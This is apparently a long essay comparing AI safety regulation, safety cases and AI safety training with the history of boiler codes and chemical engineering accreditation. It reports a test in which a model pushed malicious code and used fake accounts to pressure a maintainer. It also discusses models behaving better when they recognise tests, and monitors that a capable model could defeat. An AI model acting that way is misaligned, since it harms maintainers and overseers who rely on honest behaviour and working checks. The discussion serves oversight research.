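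The older policy also committed Anthropic to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. The third version, from 2026, drops that commitment. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the change among the company's failings, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Crossing a threshold now leads mostly to more safeguards and more explanation, and Anthropic judges whether they are enough.

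### Laws and standards without limits

State law has given these frameworks some force since January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which includes failing to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

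If Massachusetts in 1908 had told each boilermaker to publish the pressure it considered safe, and had fined any maker that exceeded its own figure, the law would have caught liars and careless firms. But the maker that set the highest figure would have found it easiest to obey. SB 53 has the same weakness. It also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

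Mowshowitz expects developers to use that freedom. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he thinks the company will rewrite the threshold or find some other way around it. He also concedes that rules would have to be loose from the start if nobody could ever relax them. ASME also revised its boiler code regularly, but it did so through a committee that included users and insurers, and no manufacturer could raise the limit for its own boiler shortly before selling it.

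The fines may even discourage strict promises. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker document alongside its scaling policy, a "frontier compliance framework", and that the framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Amodei again cited flexibility in defence. Any company's lawyers would advise the same approach, since stricter promises carry a greater risk of fines.

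SB 53 leaves room for a real code. Developers must describe how they build national and international standards into their frameworks, and if a committee wrote measurable limits for AI models, that requirement would already apply to them. The standards available today are about management. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers who is responsible for an organisation's AI work, how the organisation assesses risks and effects on people, and how it audits itself and corrects faults. An accredited certifier can confirm that a company does all this. Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025, before it had trained any of the models discussed above. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so a buyer can't tell from it whether a given model will explain how to make a nerve agent.

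The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is looser still. It sorts its advice under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. NIST issues no certificates for it, and organisations choose their own metrics and their own tolerance for risk.

Procedures are worth having. California's boiler orders consisted largely of procedure, and they could be brief about the boilers themselves because they incorporated ASME's pressure rule. ISO/IEC 42001 also consists largely of procedure, but it incorporates no comparable rule.

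### The European code

The European Union has come closest to the way ASME's code became law. Under that approach, experts draft a code, a government recognises it, and companies can show that they obey the law by following it. Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 to support the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

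The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most powerful models. Under the act, a model is presumed to be in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories must assess four risks in every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, signatories define tiers, usually by what the model can do, and state which tiers they will accept.

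The developer must then add a safety margin. The code lists what the margin has to allow for, including improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and people who get round the safeguards. The reasoning is much like that behind the boiler code's safety factor, but ASME's committee chose a number, while the European drafters left it to each company. Even so, since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the act, so a European official could in principle reject a margin as too small. No American official has that power under SB 53.

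Europe also plans *harmonised standards*, which are more like ASME's book. If a company follows one, regulators presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. These standards concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and do not set limits for general-purpose models. The Commission ordered them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. ASME's committee had taken about three and a half years to write its code for boilers, which engineers had understood for decades. The European standards bodies missed the deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until October 2025. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems by up to 16 months, largely because the standards companies needed in order to comply did not exist.

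### The White House Accord

The newest set of rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes what is due and when. By the end of December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

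The phrase "minimum internal standards" doesn't specify whether the six companies will write one standard or six. The Accord also has no legal force, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling it nonbinding. Still, a shared minimum accepted by several competitors would be new in AI. Controls on computer systems are a promising subject for one, because an outsider can inspect them more easily than a model's intentions.

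Secrecy could undermine federal vetting as a substitute for a code. Newsday (2026) reported that in June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The administration did not publish the framework behind the order, and by September a coalition of advocacy groups was asking for it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Boilermakers in every state could buy ASME's code and write to the committee about mistakes they found, but the public cannot check a confidential framework this way.

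### Safety cases

Because no shared limit exists, a developer that wants to show its model is safe has to argue for this in a safety case. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator may not start work until the regulator has accepted its case. AI developers have begun to write safety cases, but they do not need a regulator to accept them.

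Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the fullest example. Its part on misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its makers would reject, rests on eight numbered claims. The argument starts from a definition:

**risk = probability that a misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop**

Anthropic applies this to three kinds of misalignment and adds up the results.

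| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Will safeguards stop the worst harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

This equation multiplies a few inputs, as the pressure rule does, but its inputs are words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", so a reader who disagrees with one has nothing to measure. Mowshowitz calls the equation an accounting identity, true but not obviously useful, because he doesn't know how anyone would add up the harm in practice.

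The evidence for these likelihood estimates varies in quality. To support the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current ones, and alignment tests. Mowshowitz accepts the claim, mainly because people would probably have noticed a problem that showed up everywhere, but he finds some of the supporting arguments hard for an outsider to evaluate. He rejects the related claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to stop the harm, because pervasive misalignment, if it exists, has already escaped detection, which is a poor sign for the safeguards.

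Anthropic also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities, such as reasoning without leaving a trace in their written working. It assumes they do not. Boiler inspectors, by contrast, had separate numbers for the plate and the seam, so a mistake about one did not affect the other.

Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in earlier reports. According to Webull, the company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose "low", partly because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. That choice is a safety margin of a sort, equal to the difference between the two ratings.

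### METR's verdict

METR has reviewed several of these reports, and its agreement has become more qualified. In March 2026 it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). Its main worry was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would weaken the results. METR had also seen some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed. Its confidence rested partly on evidence from outside the report, since the public had by then used the model for weeks without a major incident.

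Three METR researchers reviewed a section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the safeguards and the alignment training. The first reason weakens as models become more capable with every release.

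They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had a similar problem, because they had no test that a bad boiler would reliably fail.

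Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had reason to prefer a kinder review, so the criticisms are probably at least as strong as a short look at the evidence warranted.

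### Whether the tests measure safety

Safety cases depend on tests, and Silva and Oduro's survey found that most AI safety research does too. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it across dozens of models. Many correlated closely. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and more capable models do better on it largely because they know more.

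A benchmark that tracks ability is still useful, because a model that knows the facts misleads people less often. But a rising score can't show that the developer's safety work had any effect. Another problem, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company's training made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks.

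Cotra, who works with METR, thinks people are talking about verifying companies' safety claims before the science is ready. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants more evidence first, as much of it public as possible, so that rival companies can copy what works and outside scientists can judge the evaluators. The Franklin Institute gathered and published this kind of evidence on boilers long before there were institutions to use it. AI may well have auditors and deadlines before anybody knows what to measure.

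### What a margin of safety would mean

Early boiler rules were crude too. Congress based its limits on a single reference boiler, and ASME used a safety factor of 5. On this view, AI safety is simply young, and AI developers should set rough limits now, leave a wide margin, and refine both later.

This works tolerably for risks that depend on what a model *can* do. If a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out a certain kind of research, a developer can add safeguards at a lower capability level and treat the gap as the margin. But the gap has to be wider than the next model's improvement, and improvements are uneven. Mowshowitz describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several ordinary releases, so it would have exceeded a margin one release wide. The tests also have to keep working near the limit, and the February tests had already saturated.

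Margins are much harder to define for risks that depend on what a model *will* do, because a model may behave differently when it notices a test. Take the simplest version of the problem. A model misbehaves at some fixed rate in real use, recognises a certain share of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The testers then see only part of the true rate:

**true rate = observed rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)**

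Suppose testing finds one bad act in 10,000 runs. If the model recognises none of the tests, that is the true rate. If it recognises 80% of them and behaves well in those, the true rate is five times higher, one in 2,000, and a safety factor of 5 leaves no margin. At 99%, the true rate is a hundred times higher. The right factor therefore depends on the share of tests the model recognises, which nobody knows because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If it recognises every test, no factor is large enough.

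Boiler inspectors didn't have this problem, because steel behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A boiler that held at the higher pressure of the yearly water test was safe at its working pressure. Testers can try the same with a model by giving it stronger temptations to misbehave than it would meet in practice. But more extreme scenarios also look more artificial, so the model is more likely to recognise them as tests.

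In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Newer Claude models behaved better in replays of the scenario, and they also said more often that they were being tested, according to the Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The newer models are safer if training explains it, but if awareness does, the test has become less informative and they may be no safer.

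That test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. An inspector could have checked both settings beforehand without any theory of the model's goals. An inspector could also check what share of a model's actions a monitor reviews and how many planted attacks the monitor catches. A committee could set minimums for these by rough agreement, as ASME's did with its factor of 5. The minimums would apply to the equipment around the model, in the spirit of Leveson's independent shutdown mechanism. But a capable enough model might still defeat a monitor that had caught every attack people thought to plant.

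## How a field settles what its members must learn

Somebody has to train the people who would set minimum standards for AI monitors and check that companies meet them. Most of that training now comes from online courses and fellowships of a few weeks or months, and no outside body inspects what they teach. Chemical engineering was similar around 1900. A handful of universities taught it, each in its own way, and the established societies of chemists and mechanical engineers saw no need for a separate subject. By 1925 it had a common core, a standard textbook and a list of approved degrees.

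### Degrees came before the core

George Davis, an English consultant, gave twelve lectures on chemical engineering in Manchester in 1887 and later expanded them into a handbook, published in 1901. He arranged it by the operations that many industries share, including evaporation, crystallisation and distillation. According to the Science History Institute's *George E. Davis*, this was unusual because other authors wrote about one industry at a time, such as brewing, dyeing or acid making.

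Davis's lectures influenced Lewis Norton, a chemistry professor at MIT, who started Course X in 1888. MIT's *History* calls it the world's first four-year curriculum in chemical engineering. Students took general mechanical engineering and spent part of their time on industrial chemistry. According to Invention & Technology's *America's High-Tech Triumph*, William Walker later took over a languishing, miscellaneous set of courses in the two subjects and made them into a unified programme.

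During the First World War, a British blockade kept German dyes and drugs out of the United States, and American companies had to make chemicals that only Germany had made before. This exposed the weakness of the older teaching. According to *A Century of Contributions*, engineers who had memorised existing processes could supervise an established plant but were at a loss with a new one. In 1915 the consultant Arthur D. Little proposed, in a report to MIT's president, that students learn the steps that processes share instead of whole processes. The report was the first to use the term *unit operations*, according to the Science History Institute's *Arthur D. Little, William H. Walker, and Warren K. Lewis*.

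Historians disagree about how much credit Little deserves for unit operations. Distillations, a history of science magazine, credits Davis with the idea and Little only with the name. Cohen, in *The early history of chemical engineering*, thinks that later writers have looked for unit operations in the 1880s because the idea matters so much to them now. Cohen points out that universities began teaching chemical engineering in that decade, and that unit operations played no part at first. If so, the field awarded degrees for nearly thirty years before it settled what students had to learn. The lack of an agreed core is therefore a poor reason to conclude that AI safety will never be a profession.

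### One course for every industry

Distillation shows why the idea worked. When a mixture of two liquids boils, the vapour contains more of the liquid that boils more easily. A distillery uses this to get spirit out of fermented mash, and a refinery uses it to get petrol out of oil. Both use a tall column, with one product leaving at the top and another at the bottom.

Nothing disappears inside the column, so whatever goes in must come out. This holds for the total weight and also for the lighter liquid on its own. Write *z*, *t* and *b* for the fraction of lighter liquid in the feed, the top product and the bottom product. The two balances together give:

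**share of the feed that leaves at the top = (z − b) ÷ (t − b)**

Energy balances too. Most columns condense the vapour at the top and send some of the liquid back down, which improves the separation. If a plant returns three kilograms for every one it keeps, it has to condense four kilograms of vapour per kilogram of product, and the cooling water must carry that heat away. Here are both calculations for two invented plants:

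| | Distillery | Refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Feed per hour | 100 kg of mash | 100 tonnes of oil |
| Lighter liquid in the feed | 10% (alcohol) | 41% (petrol) |
| Lighter liquid in the top product | 91% | 95% |
| Lighter liquid in the bottom product | 1% | 5% |
| Top product per hour | 10 kg | 40 tonnes |
| Heat to condense 1 kg of vapour | about 1,000 kJ | about 300 kJ |
| Heat to remove at the top per hour | 40 MJ | 48,000 MJ |

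The refinery handles a thousand times as much material as the distillery and shares no ingredients with it. But a student who can work through one column of the table can work through the other, because only the physical data change. Real crude oil contains thousands of substances, so the refinery's engineers have far more arithmetic to do, but they start from the same balances.

The balances also catch mistakes. If 10 kg of alcohol goes in every hour and the instruments account for only 9 kg, the plant has a leak or a bad meter, and the engineer knows it without understanding anything else about the process.

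Walker and two MIT colleagues, Warren Lewis and William McAdams, worked out equations of this kind for the main operations and published them in 1923 as *Principles of Chemical Engineering*. Teachers anywhere could then use the book to teach the course.

### How accreditation began and how it works

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) was founded in 1908. By the early 1920s, 78 American schools claimed to teach chemical engineering, and the Institute set up a committee under Little to study them. In 1922 the committee concluded that chemical engineering rested on unit operations. The conclusion was controversial, probably in part because Little had coined the term. A second committee then spent three years judging the programmes, and in June 1925 it named 14 as satisfactory.

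Chemical engineering seems to have been the first branch of engineering to use accreditation. AIChE's *Institute Milestones* describes it as the first profession to do so, but the American Medical Association had already been grading medical schools for years. The episode fits Andrew Abbott's account of professions as rivals well. Unit operations gave chemical engineers a subject that neither chemists nor mechanical engineers taught, and accreditation let them decide which schools could claim to teach it.

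In 1932 the main engineering societies founded the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD), which extended accreditation to other branches. It spread slowly. NC State, the state university in Raleigh, introduced chemical engineering in 1899 and first got the Council's approval for the 1948–49 academic year. The Council became ABET in 1980, and ABET now accredits degrees in computing as well as engineering. A review goes like this:

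1. ABET publishes its criteria. Eight general ones apply to every degree, on matters such as students, curriculum, staff and facilities, and further criteria depend on the subject in the degree's title.
2. The department writes a self-study, a long report that sets out evidence on each criterion. Under ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027*, the department has to demonstrate that it complies.
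3. A team of volunteers from universities and industry visits for a few days, reads marked student work, and interviews staff and students.
4. The department gets a chance to answer the team's findings, and then a commission votes. It can accredit the degree, demand repairs by a deadline, or refuse.
5. Approval lasts six years at most, after which the department starts again.

### From courses to outcomes

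For most of the twentieth century, the accreditation criteria prescribed how much mathematics, science and design a degree had to include. Departments complained that this left no room to experiment. ABET approved new criteria in the late 1990s and made them compulsory in 2001. Departments now had to state what their graduates should be able to do, measure whether they could do it, and use the results to improve teaching. The required abilities included teamwork, communication and professional responsibility as well as technical skills.

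Accreditation still sets requirements for coursework as well as outcomes. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) lists five outcomes for a bachelor's degree, including the ability to design and evaluate a computing-based solution and to make informed judgements based on legal and ethical principles. The criteria "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses", yet they require at least 30 credit hours of computing.

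The main study of the change is *Engineering Change* (2006), by Lisa Lattuca, Patrick Terenzini and Fredericks Volkwein. They surveyed engineers who had graduated in 1994 and in 2004, and the later group reported greater ability on all nine of the skills in the survey. The largest gap was in awareness of social and global issues, which the old criteria had neglected. But the engineers rated themselves, and those from 1994 had to look back a decade. No large group of universities stayed on the old rules for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from employers, who were asking for the same skills in those years. The study is decent evidence that departments taught what the new criteria required, but much weaker evidence that they produced better engineers.

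An agreed core can also leave out safety for a long time. AIChE had run meetings on the safety of ammonia plants since the early 1950s. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, it set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety, whose early projects included a programme to improve the teaching of safety in degrees, according to *A history of process safety and loss prevention* (2009). Even so, ABET did not require chemical engineering degrees to cover the hazards of chemical processes until the early 2010s, more than 85 years after the first list of approved schools. The change came after federal investigators examined a fatal explosion at a small plant in Florida and recommended the requirement.

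### Where people learn AI safety

AI safety has a loose ladder of programmes that nobody designed as a whole. The usual first rung is BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses. Its *Technical AI Safety* describes a 30-hour course meant to make people strong candidates for fellowships further up. Groups of about eight people read for two or three hours, then discuss the reading with an expert for two. ML4Good (2026), which runs nine-day camps for about 20 people, names BlueDot's courses as a typical first step for its applicants. ARENA, a London bootcamp in machine learning for safety work, comes next. Its call for applicants (2026) notes that alumni go on to fellowships such as MATS, which pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors for a research project of 10 to 12 weeks.

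Two of the more advanced training programmes, MATS and ARENA, each accepted about one applicant in seventeen for summer 2026. MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Its experimental research track took 107 of 1,683 applicants, while computing infrastructure took 6 of 277. ARENA (2026) had 571 applicants, up from about 370 in the January round. Its report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure is probably right, because 8 people turned down their places and 27 started. MATS has since gone from two cohorts a year to three and added a biosecurity track, according to its autumn call (2026).

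It is less clear that the programmes know whom to pick. MATS (2026) reviewed five cohorts and found that its timed coding test predicted admission fairly well: a random admitted applicant had a better score than a random rejected one 70–78% of the time. But the score had almost no relation to the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. This is partly a statistical artefact, because those admitted had mostly scored well and differed little. Still, the whole application explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

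Mentors in different areas also looked for different skills. Those in interpretability put most weight on mathematics and research skill, while those in control and oversight valued software engineering and the ability to work with others. In capability evaluation, the ability to work with others counted slightly against an applicant, if it counted at all. Chemical engineers could settle on a core partly because employers in different industries needed the same calculations, but AI safety's mentors don't yet agree on what a newcomer should be good at.

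MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. A voluntary survey of 123 alumni, which MATS (2026) warns is skewed towards the successful, asked what the fellowship had done for them. Skills got the most mentions, at 32, but a stronger CV got 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The fellowship seems to help alumni as much by giving them a credential as by teaching them. ARENA surveyed its 26 finishers on their last day. Six had jobs in the field, all secured before the course began, and another six were going through a hiring process, two of them because of ARENA.

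BlueDot Impact's figures are harder to interpret. It advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. It also says that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well, but a quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500. An accreditor would ask about the difference. Perhaps many of the 10,000 never finished, or perhaps an impactful role can be in some other field.

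ARENA's reports are the closest thing the field has to a self-study. They cover admissions, teaching, staffing and complaints. But they rely almost entirely on participants' ratings of themselves, such as their confidence in evaluations, which rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. ABET expects departments to use direct evidence as well, such as marked work.

### What the syllabuses share

ARENA's syllabuses from 2023 and 2026 and BlueDot's current course give a fair picture of what the field thinks a technical newcomer should know:

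| Topic | ARENA, 2023 | ARENA, summer 2026 | BlueDot, technical course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | Yes | Optional week | Prerequisite |
| Interpretability | Yes | One week | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment training | Yes | One week | Alignment training |
| Training at scale | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluations | No | One week | Yes, with red-teaming |
| AI control | No | New exercises | Yes |
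| Scalable oversight | No | No, but participants asked for it | Yes |
| Final project | Yes | One week | Separate course |

*AI control* means using monitors and restrictions so that a model can't do serious harm even if it tries. *Scalable oversight* is the usual name for indirect supervision, such as debate between models.

BlueDot's students read about these methods and discuss them, while ARENA's students implement them in code. In the first week, ARENA's students build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch in one day. ARENA's report on its second run, in 2023, describes a course with the same core topics except evaluations. The stable part of ARENA's syllabus is therefore mostly machine learning, which anyone building AI systems would also need. The parts specific to safety are the newest and change the most.

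Participants' estimates of how long they would have needed to learn the 2026 material alone also suggest this. They estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning and only 1.3 for evaluations, though the course spent one week on each. Only one of the 26 chose evaluations as a favourite. Several said the evaluations exercises were less polished than the others, and some wanted clearer guidance on what makes a good evaluation, including baselines and statistical significance. These are impressions from a small group, but ARENA's students found evaluations the thinnest part of the course, and evaluations are what the new auditing laws will require most.

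Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) overlaps only partly with ARENA's curriculum or BlueDot's technical course. It has a chapter on safety engineering, which covers accident models and rare disasters, and others on complex systems and governance. Neither programme lists safety engineering as a topic, so someone could complete both without studying how other industries analyse accidents. Dobbe makes roughly the same complaint about the field's research.

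### The accreditor's view of AI degrees

Universities are opening AI degrees quickly. The Rochester Institute of Technology launched a bachelor's degree in autumn 2026 (RIT, 2026). ABET has no criteria in force for such degrees but is close to adopting them. In October 2024 it made CSAB, the society that leads its work on computing degrees, responsible for AI and machine learning as well. Draft criteria followed a year later, and the computing commission approved the new criteria in July 2026 (CSAB, 2026). A final vote is due on 6 November, and the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027.

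The draft that ABET put out for comment would require at least 42 credit hours of AI, 9 of mathematics and statistics, and a major project. Its seven fundamental topics include machine learning, data engineering, system architecture, and "Ethics and responsible AI". The word "safety" does not appear, and the only outcome added for AI graduates is that they can apply AI techniques to build solutions to complex problems. A department could teach dangerous-capability testing under the ethics topic, but the draft would not require it.

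ABET has demanded more of cybersecurity degrees. Every one it accredits must teach students to apply six concepts: confidentiality, integrity, availability, risk, adversarial thinking and systems thinking. The last three would suit AI degrees too. But cybersecurity degrees exist to teach protection, while AI degrees teach students to build things, as chemical engineering degrees did in 1925.

According to CSAB, ABET is also considering a proposal to require every computing degree to cover the responsible use of AI, with a decision due in autumn 2027. How much the requirement adds will depend on whether departments interpret it as teaching students to test AI systems or as telling them when they may use a chatbot.

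### Whether AI safety has unit operations

A unit operation combines a relation that holds in every plant, such as the mass balance, with a short list of properties to measure for each substance. If AI safety has anything similar, a student who learned it on this year's models should be able to use it on next year's. Four subjects in the current syllabuses are plausible candidates.

*Threat modelling* means working out who might cause harm with a system, what steps they would have to take, and which of those steps the system makes easier. For a nerve agent, the steps include finding a recipe, buying the ingredients, making the compound and spreading it. If the laboratory work is the hard part, a quiz on chemical facts is a poor test of how dangerous the system is. The analysis carries over well to new models because the steps depend on chemistry and the attacker, which a new model doesn't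 change, but it carries over less well when the attacker is the model itself, since its abilities change with every release. Threat modelling also produces only a list of things to test, without quantities.

*Capability elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, supporting software or extra training. Only the goal carries over from one model to the next, and supporting software that made up for one model's poor memory may be useless to its successor. A more serious problem is that evaluators have no known total to check their results against. A distiller who can account for only 9 kg of alcohol out of 10 knows that some is missing, but an evaluator whose model solves 50% of the tasks, and then 70% with better tools, can't tell whether the limit is 72% or 95%.

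*Evaluation statistics* apply equally to any model, past or future, because they concern samples and not models. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 68. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by luck nearly one time in four, so the result does not show that the second is better. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate in runs of that kind is below about one in 1,000, which is three divided by the number of runs. This limit applies only to runs of that kind, so extra runs won't help if the model recognises them as tests.

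*Interpretability tools* fall in between. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier meant to read some property from a model's intermediate computations, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers have to fit a new probe for each model, but engineers also have to measure the boiling behaviour of each new liquid. A chemist can check a boiling point by boiling the liquid, whereas nobody has an equally direct way to check a probe meant to detect deception, because that would require already knowing when the model was deceiving people. Interpretability tools also depend on models' internal workings, so a new design could make many of them useless.

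Statistics is the strongest candidate for required study in AI safety, followed by threat modelling. Both are borrowed, since every experimental science uses statistics and security engineers were modelling threats long before language models existed. A field can still define its own territory with borrowed material, as chemical engineering did. Arthur D. Little chose the parts of physics that a chemical engineer needed, such as the conservation of mass, and arranged them around recurring tasks. Somebody could do the same for evaluations, with a fixed sequence in which the student models the threat, elicits the ability, measures it with proper statistics and estimates how far the model recognised the test. Other fields can't supply the last step, and no textbook covers it yet.

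### When the methods change every year

ARENA's organisers write that techniques in AI safety can become obsolete "within a matter of months", so they update their course to keep up. Soon after the January 2026 round they finished its largest expansion so far, adding a chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, three new topics in interpretability, and material on AI control. The next cohort liked the additions but struggled with the volume. Some participants said that they and others got only about halfway through the interpretability week, and some of the new exercise sets took longer than a day. One asked whether interpretability still deserved so much time, given what companies now wanted.

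An accreditor could not keep up with changes in safety techniques. CSAB took charge of AI degrees in October 2024, and ABET will first use the new criteria in the 2027–28 review cycle. A list of required safety techniques from 2024 would be three years old before any department had to meet it, and ABET might then hold departments to it for years. Accreditation would do harm if it forced universities to keep teaching methods that researchers had dropped.

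ABET's cybersecurity criteria suggest a way around this. Because attackers constantly change their methods, the criteria list concepts and broad areas, such as software security and human security, rather than particular tools or attacks. Each department decides which current techniques to teach. Criteria for AI safety could likewise list threat modelling, the statistics of rare failures and the design of tests for models that may recognise they are being tested. Departments could then choose the models and software for the exercises and replace them every year.

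Employers would object, since many want people who can use the latest tools. MIT met a similar demand by teaching unit operations in the classroom and, from 1916, sending students into working plants to learn one company's methods through the Practice School, which Little and Walker set up. MATS, with nearly as many mentors as fellows, already works a lot like the Practice School. ARENA is the closest equivalent to the classroom, but the material it can teach unchanged from year to year is mostly general machine learning.

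## How engineers are licensed and what licensing has achieved

In the United States, an engineer needs a state licence to sign the drawings for a public bridge. A degree approved by ABET isn't enough, and the state can later revoke the licence. All fifty states license engineers, but most American engineers legally work without a licence.

### How the states came to license engineers

Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907 because of bad maps. Anyone who wanted to irrigate with the state's water had to apply for a permit and file a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs. When Clarence Johnston became state engineer in 1903, he found that lawyers and notaries were drawing the maps and signing them as engineers or surveyors. The maps were so unreliable that his staff had trouble supervising the distribution of water. Johnston and some colleagues wrote a bill to register engineers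 and surveyors with a state board, and the legislature passed it over the objections of people who profited from the lack of rules.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) is the national association of state licensing boards. Its *The History of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying* (2020) quotes Johnston's later comment that "a most astonishing change took place within a few months" in the maps people filed. Luna's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* (2020) traces the law to mining permits, but water maps are the more likely origin because the NCEES account draws on a letter Johnston wrote. The law was not a response to deaths. In Abbott's terms, engineers had taken jurisdiction over water maps from lawyers and notaries.

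Louisiana followed in 1908, Illinois began to license structural engineers in 1915, and six more states passed laws in 1919. The boards did not recognise one another's licences, so an engineer who worked in several states needed a licence from each, much as boilermakers once had to meet conflicting state rules. In November 1920 seven boards sent delegates to Chicago to found the national council. The delegates tried to agree on mutual recognition but ran into trouble because Illinois law required a written examination and the agreement did not.

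Two disasters also led to licence laws. On 12 March 1928 the St. Francis dam in Los Angeles County failed and killed an estimated 400 people. Investigators reached no firm conclusion about the cause, but California began to regulate civil engineers and set up a dam safety programme. On 18 March 1937 natural gas exploded in a school in New London, Texas, and killed nearly 300 students and teachers. To save on heating, the school had been drawing gas from an oilfield line through an unauthorised tap, according to EBSCO's *Texas school explosion of 1937*. Gas leaked into the building, and a shop teacher's electric sander ignited it. That year the Texas legislature created a board to license engineers. Texas also became the first state to require suppliers to add a strong-smelling chemical to natural gas so that people would notice leaks, according to ASCE Texas' *New London School Explosion*.

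Luna thinks the disasters made California and Texas act much faster than other states, some of which debated a law for more than four years. But when the school exploded, 40 states already licensed at least some of their engineers. Professional societies had been campaigning for such laws since at least 1922, when the American Association of Engineers called for one in every state. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), 28 states had laws when the society was formed in 1934, another 17 passed them between 1935 and 1940, and Montana was last in 1947. Luna names only California and Texas as states that acted because of a disaster, so the others would probably have licensed engineers at about the same time without the disasters.

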